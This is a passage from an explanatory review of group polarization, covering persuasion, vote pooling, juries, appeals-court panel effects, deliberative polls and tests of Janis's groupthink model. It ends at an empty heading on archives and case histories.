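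People may also persuade themselves by repeating their own opinions. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. Stating an opinion repeatedly made people's views more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. A long meeting in which everybody agrees could therefore polarize its members even if nobody says anything new.

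Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued in 1977 that arguments and social comparison work together: people shift because they want to match or outdo others, and arguments make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur disagreed in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, maintaining that arguments alone could adequately explain polarization. *Meta-analysis*, a recent paper on research methods, still uses the dispute as an example of an unanswered theoretical question.

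Both theories also overpredict polarization. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) objects that they predict it in every like-minded group discussing a matter of judgment, however members' opinions are distributed. If one member holds an extreme view and four hold a mild one, pressure to agree could easily draw the extreme member toward the others. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) similarly objects that neither theory explains how arguments or norms combine with majority influence and the pressure to reach consensus.

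### Group identity

Self-categorization theory holds that the direction of a shift depends on which outsiders the group's members compare themselves with. People who think of themselves as members of a group adopt the position that seems typical of it, and the comparison affects what seems typical. Engineers who compare themselves with lawyers may see boldness as typical of engineers and move toward it. If they compare themselves with test pilots, they may see caution as typical instead. The theory therefore predicts that the same people with the same arguments can shift in either direction.

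In an early test described by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, Willem Doise asked students for their opinions of their own school. Groups shifted further toward the extreme when members also had to guess what students at a rival school thought of them. But the difference fell just short of significance, even on a one-tailed test, and it disappeared when members answered privately afterwards. Thinking about the rival may have made members more willing to agree in public without changing what they thought. Doise's result also concerns the size of the shift, while the theory's most distinctive prediction is that a different rival can reverse the shift's direction.

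### Pooling evidence and counting votes

A group can polarize because its members are reasoning well. Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton (2014), in *Risk Taking and Information Aggregation in Groups*, gave 84 students £10 each to invest. The investment's success depended on which of two packs of cards the experimenters had drawn from a bag. The good pack held two black aces and one red, and the bad pack held two red and one black. Each student privately saw one card from the chosen pack, then joined a group of three whose members could share what they had seen.

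One black card raises the chance of the good pack from 1/2 to 2/3, and three black cards, from three separate draws, raise it to 8/9. With the payoffs in this experiment, a player who cares only about average earnings should invest £7 after one black card and £10 after three. Three such players who have each seen a black card will therefore move from £7 to £10 when they share what they saw. If all three have seen red cards, they should move from £3 to nothing. Both shifts are group polarization, and both result from correct reasoning.

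The students shared their cards readily but did not always draw the right conclusions from them. If the other two members reported one black card and one red, the reports cancelled out, and a student had no reason to change the amount invested. About half changed it anyway, and they tended to give more weight to the card that conflicted with their own. In most groups, all three members also chose the same investment, even though they earned nothing extra for agreeing. Bougheas and colleagues think persuasion explains most of this agreement. Pooling is therefore a sound account of how a group should use separate evidence, but it only partly describes what real groups do.

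The sampling argument of Kerr and colleagues implies that groups can polarize without discussion. Suppose a group of five decides by majority, and each member independently favours the risky option with probability 0.6. The chance that all five favour it is 0.6⁵, or 0.078, the chance that exactly four do is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or 0.259, and the chance that exactly three do is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 0.346. The group therefore chooses the risky option with probability 0.683, compared with 0.6 for each member. If each member favours it with probability 0.4, the group chooses it with probability 0.317, a cautious shift of the same size.

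Vote counting cannot explain why members' private opinions change after discussion, as they did in the studies of de Gaulle and of risk. Simple compromise cannot explain a shift in the group's average, because the average stays the same if everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward it. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* notes that a model based on mutual influence can shift the average only by giving extremists more influence over moderates than moderates have over extremists.

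### When one vote rarely decides

Eliaz, Ray and Razin kept one idea from diffusion of responsibility: a vote in a group matters less than a choice made alone, because it is seldom pivotal (decisive for the outcome). In their model, this can make a voter either bolder or more careful, depending on what the group would do anyway.

In an example from Jagau and Offerman, a voter chooses between €5 for sure and a 50 per cent chance of €20. The voter is pessimistic and squares the chance of getting at least a given amount, so 50 per cent counts as only 25 per cent. The gamble is then worth €5 to the voter, who is indifferent between the two options when choosing alone. This way of valuing gambles is a form of rank-dependent utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes.

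Now suppose that the voter's choice is pivotal 40 per cent of the time and that the group otherwise takes the sure €5. A safe vote guarantees €5. A risky vote gives a 20 per cent chance of €20, a 60 per cent chance of €5 and a 20 per cent chance of nothing, which the voter values at €3.80, so the voter chooses safety. If the group would otherwise gamble, the same voter, with the same tastes, values a risky vote at €5 and a safe one at €3.80, and so votes for the gamble.

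To test this explanation against conformity, Jagau and Offerman ran an experiment with 280 people in Amsterdam. Participants sat in groups of five and chatted for three minutes to get acquainted. They then made six choices alone, such as between €7 for sure and a 20 per cent chance of €35, and faced the same choices again under new conditions. Some had a default option that took effect 60 per cent of the time whatever they chose. Some learned which option most of their group had preferred. For some, one randomly chosen member's decision determined everyone's pay.

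The default had little effect by itself. When participants knew nothing about the others' preferences, they switched toward the default in 26.6 per cent of the possible cases and away from it in 24.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Shifts toward risk were more common when the default was risky, but shifts toward caution were not more common when it was safe. Knowing the majority's preference had a much larger effect. Without a default, people in the minority switched 42 per cent of the time and people in the majority 14 per cent. When their decision could set the others' pay, the figures were 53 and 15 per cent.

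Mistakes could produce some of this gap even if nobody wanted to conform, because a person who ticked an option by mistake is more likely to have landed in the minority and to switch to the popular choice on a second try. But mistakes cannot explain why the gap was wider when other people's money was at stake. Among participants who knew the majority's preference, with or without a default, the gap was 17 percentage points when a decision affected only the person's own pay and 35 points when it could set everyone's. When the default and the majority's preference conflicted, people followed the majority more often (36 against 23 per cent). These results support conformity as a cause of choice shifts, although the groups never discussed the gambles.

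### What predicts risk or caution

Five conditions help to predict which way a group will move, with unequal support.

| Condition | Toward risk | Toward caution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial lean | Most members already favour the risk | Most members already favour safety | Strong for attitudes, mixed for paid gambles |
| Stock of arguments | More or better arguments for going ahead | More or better arguments for holding back | Good |
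| Composition | Members are all on the bold side | Members are all on the careful side | Good |
| Default option | The risk goes ahead if the group does not agree | The safe course stands if the group does not agree | Weak for how members vote, certain for how votes are counted |
| Who bears the loss | No consistent effect | Others will suffer if the gamble fails | Mixed |

On questionnaires, the members' initial lean is the best single predictor of the direction of a group's shift, though it predicts shifts toward risk better than shifts toward caution. Colin Fraser and colleagues found in 1971 that groups moved from 2.42 to 1.67 on a seven-point scale when members leaned toward risk. When members leaned toward caution, groups moved only from 5.27 to 5.45, which was not significant. Initial lean did not predict the shift in Zajonc's experiment with the two lights. At odds of 80 to 20, men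 who mostly bet on the safer light when alone moved toward risk in groups. That shift narrowly missed significance, but it is a reason not to assume that a finding about opinions of de Gaulle will hold for bets.

Myers and Bishop counted the arguments made during discussions in one experiment and found that 76 per cent supported the side that was already more popular. The more lopsided the arguments were, the further the group moved. However, a stronger initial lean could explain both the more one-sided arguments and the larger shift. The experiments at Hope College and on divided groups are better evidence because the researchers controlled what members exchanged or which views they brought.

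A group's composition matters because a group can lean one way on average and still contain opponents. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 391 groups of three discuss by text American policies such as police use of facial recognition. They measured how far each person's opinion was from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 3. In groups without opposing views, the average rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during the discussion. In groups with at least one supporter and one opponent, it rose from 1.92 to 1.96, a change that could be due to chance.

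The researchers had not planned the one-sided groups, but allowed them because too few people on one side of two of the policies had signed up. The comparison was therefore not randomized, although it held up after adjustment for topic and starting opinions. They also measured each member's distance from neutral, which can fall on average while the group's average opinion moves further from neutral. This can happen when a lone opponent gives way, as in the example of +5, +2, +1 and −2. Li and colleagues therefore show that opposition can keep individuals from becoming more extreme, but not that it keeps a group's decision from shifting.

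A default's effect on how members vote is doubtful. Besides the weak result in Amsterdam, Jagau and Offerman cite an unpublished experiment by Gurdal and Miller in which a gamble went ahead unless everyone voted against it. The pivotal-vote theory predicts a risky shift under that rule, but voters moved toward caution. A default also changes which outcome a given set of votes produces. If each of five members independently favours a risk with probability 0.6, the committee will approve it only 8 per cent of the time when approval must be unanimous, but will stop it only 1 per cent of the time when rejection must be unanimous.

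Evidence on who bears the loss is harder to interpret, because "others" may mean fellow members or outsiders. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Kogan cite findings that individuals become more careful when other people's interests are at stake, but only equivocal evidence that groups do. In Amsterdam, people who had favoured the gamble against their group's majority switched to the safe option 67 per cent of the time when everyone's pay depended on them, and 34 per cent when only their own did. They may have been respecting the majority's wishes more than worrying about losses. A group's norms can also push people toward risk when lives are at stake. In *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money*, participants adjusted their choices about such gambles to match the group's, and the effect was still there three days later.

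## Juries, judges and expert panels outside the laboratory

Polarization might well be weaker among jurors and judges than among students in a laboratory. Jurors can send someone to prison, while students who discuss de Gaulle or an imaginary engineer face no consequences if their views become more extreme. Judges have also spent years learning to put the law before their own preferences. Polarization is harder to observe outside the laboratory, because researchers rarely know what the members of a real committee thought before they met.

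### Juries

In 1955, researchers from the University of Chicago audiotaped the deliberations of several juries, and the outcry led the federal government and most American states to ban access to the jury room. Since then, researchers have mostly relied on mock juries. In *Jury Decision Making*, Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) found 206 studies of deliberating juries. Two-thirds of the studies used people who heard a simulated trial and typically had 30 minutes to decide.

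The best-known result about real juries comes from Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, who led part of the Chicago project. They interviewed jurors from 225 trials to work out how each jury had split on its first ballot. The verdict most jurors favoured on that ballot became the final verdict more than 90 per cent of the time.

Kalven and Zeisel's figure is good evidence that discussion seldom overturns a jury's majority, but it shows little about what happens to jurors' private opinions. A jury that must be unanimous can only end at one extreme or the other, unless it fails to reach a verdict. If it starts 8–4 for conviction and convicts, support for conviction has risen from 67 to 100 per cent, which looks like extreme polarization. But the four who gave way may have changed their minds, or they may have agreed only to end the deliberation. The figure also depends on what jurors remembered afterwards.

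Kalven and Zeisel also asked trial judges how they would have decided roughly 3,500 cases. According to Devine and colleagues, judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of them, the jury was more lenient in 19 per cent and the judge in 3 per cent. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, a partial replication with more than 300 trials, found a similar rate of agreement, and juries were again more likely than judges to acquit. Both studies compare a group of amateurs with one professional, so they cannot show whether the juries were lenient because they were groups.

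When a jury is closely divided, the side that wants to acquit may have an advantage. In 1988, MacCoun and Kerr reviewed experiments with mock juries and found that a faction favouring acquittal won more often than an equally large faction favouring conviction, a pattern they called the leniency asymmetry. The usual explanation is that the standard of proof makes acquittal easier to defend, since a single reasonable doubt is enough to justify it.

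Real juries have not clearly behaved this way. *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, a study of 79 criminal trials in Indiana, found that 75 per cent of the juries without a two-thirds majority on the first vote ended up convicting, which suggests an asymmetry toward conviction. But a twelve-member jury without a two-thirds majority could have started at 7–5 for either conviction or acquittal. If most of the divided juries began at 7–5 for conviction, the majority may just have won. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, also identify a possible bias in how such field studies coded their data, so the direction of any asymmetry in real juries remains uncertain.

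A verdict shows how severe a decision was, but not how much risk was accepted in making it. Acquitting a defendant raises the risk of freeing a guilty person and lowers the risk of punishing an innocent one, so whether an acquittal is cautious depends on which mistake is worse.

Punitive damages, which juries award in addition to compensation to punish a defendant, give a finer measure of severity. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) asked more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service what they would each award, then had them deliberate in more than 500 mock juries. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of their members' individual awards. In contrast, discussion polarized the juries' numerical ratings of how much punishment the defendant deserved, raising high ratings and lowering low ones.

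Sunstein and colleagues attribute the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry" in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. Compromise could also produce some of the rise. Suppose six jurors favour $0, $100,000, $200,000, $400,000, $1 million and $5 million. The median is $300,000, but the average is about $1.1 million. A jury that settled on the average would award almost four times its median, even if no juror had persuaded another.

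Awards became both larger and more variable when jurors decided together, although one might expect a group to smooth out its members' quirks. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of the book that includes this research, lists this result among the main findings.

### Judges

Three judges hear each case in the United States federal courts of appeals, and two votes decide it. Many of these courts say they form panels at random, which gives researchers something like an experiment, since they can compare the votes of judges with similar politics who sit with different colleagues. Researchers usually use the party of the appointing president as a proxy for a judge's politics. A panel effect is a difference in a judge's votes that depends on who the other two judges are.

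Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, analysed 4,958 published decisions in contested areas such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental regulation. They classed each vote as liberal or conservative; a vote for a worker alleging sex discrimination, for example, counted as liberal. The table gives the share of liberal votes in the areas where the two parties' appointees differed.

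| The judge's two colleagues | Democratic appointees | Republican appointees |
|---|---|---|
| Two Republican appointees | 45% | 30% |
| One from each party | 51% | 35% |
| Two Democratic appointees | 63% | 44% |

A Democratic appointee who sat with two Republican appointees voted much like a Republican appointee who sat with two Democratic ones. Judges also followed their own party's tendency more often when both colleagues came from that party than when only one did. Sunstein and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of group polarization.

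The panels' decisions also varied with their membership. Over the whole sample, panels of three Democratic appointees reached a liberal result 61 per cent of the time and panels of three Republican appointees 34 per cent. Majority voting explains some of this gap. Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51 per cent of the time overall, and Republican appointees 38 per cent. If three judges voted independently at those rates, the majority would be liberal about 52 per cent of the time on an all-Democratic panel and 32 per cent on an all-Republican one. This benchmark is rough because the rates average over many kinds of cases and colleagues. But it suggests that all-Democratic panels were more liberal than majority voting alone would make them, while all-Republican panels were no more conservative.

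Panel effects did not appear in every area of law. In cases on abortion and capital punishment, Democratic and Republican appointees voted differently, but the party of their colleagues on the panel had no clear effect on their votes. Neither the judge's own party nor the colleagues' party predicted votes in criminal appeals, disputes over the taking of private property, or challenges to the reach of federal power.

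Nearly all these votes measure ideology rather than risk. The cases closest to risk are the 142 in which companies challenged environmental regulations. Panels of three Republican appointees ruled against industry 27 per cent of the time, and panels with two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee did so 55 per cent of the time. The difference is large, but 142 cases divided among four kinds of panel leave few in each. The judges were also deciding whether a regulation was lawful, not how much pollution is acceptable.

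The reason colleagues influence a judge's vote is harder to establish. They may persuade the judge, or the judge may think they are wrong but sign their opinion anyway, because a dissent takes work and would not change the outcome. Some judges may trade their vote for milder wording. A lone judge from the other party can also deter the majority from ignoring the law by threatening to expose them. Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate persuasion from collegiality.

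Fischman (2015), in *Interpreting Circuit Court Voting Patterns*, makes a good case that collegiality explains why judges on a panel vote alike. He reanalysed 11 earlier studies and added three new sets of data. In almost every type of case, each colleague's vote made a judge about 40 percentage points more likely to vote the same way. A strong norm of consensus would produce this pattern, and it can account for nearly all the apparent influence of colleagues' party, gender and race. If judges mainly persuaded one another, the effect would probably vary more between subjects, because some subjects offer more arguments that a colleague has not already considered.

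A norm of consensus can also hide disagreement. In *Estimating Preferences of Circuit Judges*, Fischman (2011) examined asylum cases. Panels decided 95 per cent of them unanimously, but he estimated that roughly half could have ended differently before another panel.

Even if judges were assigned to panels perfectly at random, researchers could conclude only that colleagues affect votes. Nobody records how each judge would have voted before conferring, so researchers have to infer the judge's initial leaning from the party of the appointing president. They cannot measure a choice shift directly or tell whether anyone's private opinion changed.

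The panels are not perfectly random either. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, compared more than 10,000 panels from 2008 to 2013 with over a billion simulated ones. In several of the twelve regional courts, the mix of Republican and Democratic appointees on panels was unlikely to have arisen by chance. Chilton and Levy suspect innocent causes such as vacations, workloads and judges who had to withdraw from cases. But if moderate Republican appointees happened to sit more often with Democratic appointees than other Republican appointees did, some of what looks like influence would be a difference between the judges themselves. The main analysis by Sunstein and colleagues adjusts for a judge's party, the type of case and the court, but not for the individual judge.

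The largest recent study of these courts, Cohen's *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (2025), covers about 640,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020, including the routine ones that most earlier researchers left out. A panel's political make-up was associated with the outcome in categories of case that account for about 90 per cent of the total. Democratic appointees tended to side with the seemingly weaker party, and were more willing to reverse the lower court when the parties seemed equal. Cohen recounts that two former chief judges, Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, had long argued that politics was irrelevant to most appeals.

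In *Judges Judging Judges*, Cohen and Dehejia (2024) examined more than 400,000 cases and found that appeals judges' decisions increasingly depend on whether they share the trial judge's politics.

These two studies are large enough to provide strong evidence that who sits on a panel affects its decisions. They are weaker evidence of polarization, because replacing a Republican appointee with a Democratic one changes one of the three votes, which can change the result even if the judges never speak to one another.

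### Like-minded citizens and deliberative polls

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied discussion among like-minded adults. They brought together 63 citizens in groups from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

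In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the same researchers report that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike. The participants were therefore not just going along with their neighbours in public, an explanation nobody can rule out for judges. But the 63 participants formed only about ten groups, and because group members influence one another, the experiment has closer to ten independent observations than 63. It also measured political opinions, and the participants had no decision to make and nothing at stake.

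A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, changes several of these conditions. The organisers recruit a random sample of the public, give everyone balanced briefing papers, divide them into small moderated groups and let them question experts. Participants privately fill in the same questionnaire before and after the discussions, and they don't have to agree on a joint answer.

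The mixed results of Goyal and colleagues showed that discussion of this kind need not drive people apart. But the groups they found moving toward the better-supported side were also in a deliberative poll, so moderation evidently does not stop a group from following the balance of its own arguments.

### Rate-setters and grant reviewers

Many central banks now leave interest rates to a committee. After serving as Vice Chairman of the Federal Reserve Board, the economist Alan Blinder thought that committees were slow to act. He and a colleague tested this on Princeton students in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000). The experiment used a computerised urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue balls. At a random point within the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70 per cent of one colour, and players had to guess which.

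Players could draw up to 40 balls before guessing. They began each round with 40 points, earned 60 more for a correct guess and lost one for each draw between the change and the guess, so a correct guess seven draws after the change scored 93 and a wrong one scored 33. The 100 students played some rounds alone and others in groups of five.

This experiment measured the quality of decisions, but it also bears indirectly on risk, because a player who guesses early accepts a greater chance of being wrong. Groups guessed an average of 6.60 draws after the change and individuals 6.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups were right 89.3 per cent of the time and individuals 84.3 per cent, so groups had the higher average score, 86.8 points against 83.7. Practice accounts for some of this lead in score, which fell from 3.7 to 2.3 per cent when Blinder and Morgan left out the first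 ten rounds of each kind of play. Groups seem to have made better use of the evidence without guessing any sooner or later than individuals.

In a second experiment, students with some knowledge of economics set interest rates for a simulated economy, and groups again did better than individuals. Group discussion itself seems to have helped. The later published version of *Are two heads better than one?* reports that the groups' results differed from those expected if each group had followed its average, median or best player. *Committees versus individuals*, a similar experiment at the London School of Economics, traced part of the committees' advantage to majority voting and a significant further part to members sharing information and seeing one another's votes.

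In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan found that groups without a designated leader did as well as or better than groups with one, and that groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four.

All these students were scored by a measure that defined a good decision, and everyone in a group had the same goal. Real rate-setters disagree about how much unemployment is worth accepting to bring down inflation. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how well groups read evidence, but much weaker evidence of how they settle disagreements over acceptable harm.

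Grant review panels bring specialists together, and reviewers often score applications both before and after they meet. In 2017, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had four panels of experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health score the same applications. After discussion, reviewers within each panel agreed more, but the panels agreed less with one another. An applicant who saw only one panel's scores would overestimate how much experts agreed. The reviewers were scoring merit rather than risk, and the scores within each panel converged without polarizing. Expert panels that vote on new drugs come closer to judging risk.

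### Expertise, mixed membership and moderation

Experts are also influenced by their groups. Among appeals judges, the party of a judge's colleagues predicted votes about as well as the judge's own party did, with differences of 14 and 13 percentage points respectively. None of these studies gave the same problem to trained and untrained groups, so they cannot show whether judges resist influence better than the residents of Boulder do. Firm convictions may protect people more than training does, since judges did not clearly follow their colleagues on abortion or the death penalty.

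The evidence for mixed membership is better. One Republican appointee on a panel with two Democratic appointees lowered the share of liberal results from 61 to 50 per cent, and one Democratic appointee on a panel with two Republican appointees raised it from 34 to 39 per cent. By the same rough benchmark of independent voting, changing one vote would account for about 6 points in each case. The Republican appointee thus appears to have had some influence beyond his or her own vote, and the Democratic appointee none. A norm of consensus may limit what one outsider can do, because a judge who routinely signs the majority's opinion gives the majority little reason to change it.

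The evidence on moderators is the hardest to interpret because deliberative polls combine a moderator with briefing papers, a random sample and private answers, and any of these could keep people from moving apart. To isolate the moderator's effect, researchers would have to compare like-minded groups with and without a moderator, keeping everything else the same.

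## Groupthink and how Janis's model fared in tests

Groupthink is the best-known theory of how capable committees make terrible decisions. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced it in 1971 to explain several disasters in American foreign policy, and by 1975 the word was in Webster's dictionary. Janis focused on how well a group examines its options before it decides, while polarization researchers study which way the group's opinion moves.

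### Janis's model

In *Groupthink*, Janis uses the term for the way people think when a close-knit group's desire for agreement overrides its realistic appraisal of the alternatives. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) lays out his full model as a chain of causes that begins with cohesiveness, the members' attachment to one another and to the group. Janis considered cohesiveness necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. In the model, groupthink becomes more likely if the group is also insulated from outsiders, has a directive leader who promotes a favourite option, lacks methodical procedures, or consists of people with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress also makes it more likely, especially when members face an outside threat and see little hope of a better plan than the leader's, or when recent failures have shaken their confidence.

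Under these conditions, members seek agreement for its own sake. Janis listed eight symptoms of this tendency, with examples from the Kennedy and Johnson administrations and from the navy's command in Hawaii before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

| Symptom | One of Janis's examples |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Kennedy's advisers thought they could keep the American role in invading Cuba secret, even after news of the plan leaked |
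| Collective rationalization | Admiral Kimmel's staff in Hawaii told themselves that Japan would never dare to start a war it was sure to lose |
| Belief in the group's morality | After Senator Fulbright objected to the invasion, Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions |
| Stereotypes of opponents | The advisers believed that obsolete bombers could wipe out Castro's air force |
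| Pressure on dissenters | Johnson greeted an adviser who doubted the Vietnam War as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
| Self-censorship | The historian Arthur Schlesinger opposed the invasion in a memorandum but hardly spoke up in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defence seemed to agree but had very different assumptions about the plan |
| Mindguards, who shield the group from unwelcome information | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger that the president had decided and not to push any further |

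These symptoms lead to defects in decision-making. The group considers few alternatives and doesn't think through its objectives. Members don't re-examine their preferred option when they learn of new risks, or return to the options they rejected. They seek little expert advice, favour information that supports their plan, and don't plan for setbacks. The model predicts that the decision will probably turn out badly, although it may still succeed by luck.

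Janis set a demanding standard for diagnosing groupthink. In a 1989 book that Aldag and Fuller quote, he wrote that a few symptoms are not enough and that "practically all the symptoms" must appear, along with the antecedents and the defects. A bad committee vote does not meet this standard just because the chair bullied the members or the members were too polite.

### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

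In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs under a CIA plan to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. In the meetings before the invasion, Janis writes, Kennedy probably asked more sceptical questions than anyone else. But he let the CIA's representatives answer each doubt immediately, without asking whether others shared it. At the most important meeting, he asked the advisers one by one for their votes but left out Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about.

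Eighteen months later, largely the same people responded to Soviet missiles in Cuba. They chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Janis had ruled out stupidity as the cause of the earlier failure because he considered Kennedy's advisers among the most talented people ever to serve in an American government. He credited the later success to Kennedy's changes to the group's procedures. These changes resembled the remedies Janis later recommended, such as inviting outside experts to challenge the members.

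But the two cases differed in more than procedure, because the advisers now had the Bay of Pigs to learn from and a mistake in 1962 could have started a nuclear war. Clark McCauley argued in 1989 that the missile crisis involved two decisions. The group quickly settled on a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink, and only then thought carefully about what form it should take.

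Later evidence also casts doubt on Janis's account of the failure. In 1998, Roderick Kramer reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had appeared since Janis wrote. He concluded that the advisers' wish to stay united mattered less than Janis had thought, and that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political damage each might do them. On this reading, the presidents made a bad political calculation, and a more argumentative group of advisers might not have stopped them. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) offers another explanation, that a "runaway norm" took hold among Kennedy's advisers and later among Nixon's.

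### Groupthink, conformity and risk

In ordinary conformity, people hide their doubts because they fear others' reactions. Janis cites studies in which members who felt more accepted by their group conformed less openly, presumably because they had less to fear. He predicts the opposite for groupthink, where members sincerely come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes as the group grows closer. McCauley's rereading of the cases makes this distinction less clear, because in two of the six decisions he classed as groupthink, on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some advisers agreed in public but not in private.

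Groupthink also differs from polarization, which can result from sound reasoning. The fault in groupthink is poor appraisal, whichever way opinion moves. In Janis's model, groupthink increases risk-taking only by making members overconfident. Their illusion of invulnerability makes them "willing to take extraordinary risks".

A group can therefore run a large risk without becoming any more tolerant of risk. Admiral Kimmel's staff thought a Japanese attack hardly possible; they did not decide that a high chance of one was acceptable. Suppose every member of a board would accept at most a 1 per cent chance of serious harm from a product, and the evidence supports an estimate of 3 per cent. If groupthink leads the members to ignore warnings and estimate the chance at 0.5 per cent, they will approve a product that exceeds every member's limit. An experiment that measured only how much risk they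 would accept would find no shift.

### Leaders and procedures in the laboratory

The prediction with the best experimental support is that directive leaders narrow a group's discussion. In 1977, Matie Flowers trained some students to lead groups of four by pressing for their own solution, and others by encouraging discussion. The groups had to advise a school facing money problems, failing teachers and a possible strike. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the facts in the case.

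Carrie Leana found much the same in 1985, when she gave student groups 20 minutes to decide which employees a company should lay off. Groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's solution, although members agreed with it less in private. That pattern looks more like ordinary conformity than the sincere belief Janis described.

Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, counts four laboratory studies that support the prediction about leaders and one with mixed results. *Testing the groupthink model* reports that groups whose leaders promoted a solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Groups whose members were predisposed to conform were no more prone to groupthink than other groups, which suggests the leader's behaviour mattered more than the followers' personalities.

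Aldag and Fuller object that the finding is partly true by definition. A leader who discourages alternatives will hear fewer of them, and hearing few alternatives is one of the defects the model is supposed to explain. A short discussion also does not necessarily lead to a bad decision, and Flowers did not measure the quality of the groups' decisions. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, found no harm to decisions in the experiments on cohesiveness and leadership.

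Janis's claims about poor procedures also have some support. In 1978, John Courtright asked groups of first-year students how the University of Iowa should recruit new students. He told some groups that argument was the best way to solve a problem, and others that they should cooperate because time was short. He also told half the groups that their members would get along well and the other half that they probably would not. Among the groups urged to cooperate, those told they would get along disagreed less than those told they probably would not, as Janis would predict. But the quality, creativity and feasibility of the groups' proposals did not differ.

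### Cohesiveness and threat

Cohesiveness, which is central to Janis's theory, has fared much worse in tests. In Flowers's experiment, groups of friends and groups of strangers performed alike. Leana compared strangers with students who had worked together for 15 weeks, and found that the strangers held back more information. In 1986, Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari reported a similar result from teams of business students playing a competitive management game. The more cohesive teams censored themselves less and considered more alternatives, although they also discouraged dissent more.

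In *Groupthink*, Michael Callaway and James Esser (1984) asked groups to rank items by their usefulness after a shipwreck and compared each ranking with an expert one. They manipulated cohesiveness by telling members that they were, or were not, likely to be compatible, and found no effect. When they regrouped the teams by how cohesive the members said they felt, teams of middling cohesiveness made the best decisions, and highly cohesive teams without good procedures tended to make the worst. Janis would expect this pattern, but it is weak evidence because the researchers chose the categories after seeing the results. Working well together may also have made members feel closer.

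According to Esser, a 1994 meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies by Brian Mullen and colleagues found no overall relationship between cohesiveness and decision quality. Cohesion showed signs of harming decisions in large groups when it came from personal liking, but not when it came from commitment to the task.

The best laboratory evidence for Janis's model comes from *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, 1992). The researchers thought earlier experiments had not made people feel like a group or given them anything to lose. They put 180 students into groups of three. To create cohesion, they gave some groups a name and had the members list what they had in common. The other groups got no name and listed their differences. To create a threat, they filmed half the groups and said they would use the tapes of badly run discussions in training classes.

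Each group then had to help a team of assembly workers whose output had dropped, mainly because an ageing worker called Joe could not keep up. Raters scored solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers, when the case said none were available, scored 1. Removing Joe, the answer most groups reach first, scored 3, and rotating everyone between jobs each hour scored 7.

| Average quality of solution | No threat | Threat |
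|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

The cohesive groups under threat did poorly, as Janis predicted. But the groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly, and threat made no significant difference among the cohesive groups. In a later experiment with 123 students, all in cohesive groups, the difference was clearer. Groups under threat averaged 2.17, and groups without a threat averaged 3.66.

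Even here, the poor decisions did not come with the symptoms Janis listed. Groups under groupthink conditions did not report more self-censorship, fewer alternatives or a poorer search for information than the others. Members of cohesive groups felt more comfortable raising objections than members of other groups did.

Members of cohesive groups rated the riskiness of their solution at 2.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.02 in the other groups, even though the cohesive groups' solutions were on average no better. This fits the idea that close groups run risks because they underestimate them. But the other groups had just spent five minutes listing their differences, which may have shaken their confidence, and the study had no control group that did neither this exercise nor the one given to the cohesive groups.

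The model has done badly when researchers have tested many parts of it at once. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes a 2000 experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predictions on people role-playing a decision. Two of the predicted relationships were statistically significant in the predicted direction and seven in the opposite direction. With 23 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone should produce about one significant result, in one direction or the other. Park concluded that Janis was "only partially correct", which Aldag considers much too kind.

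### Archives and case histories

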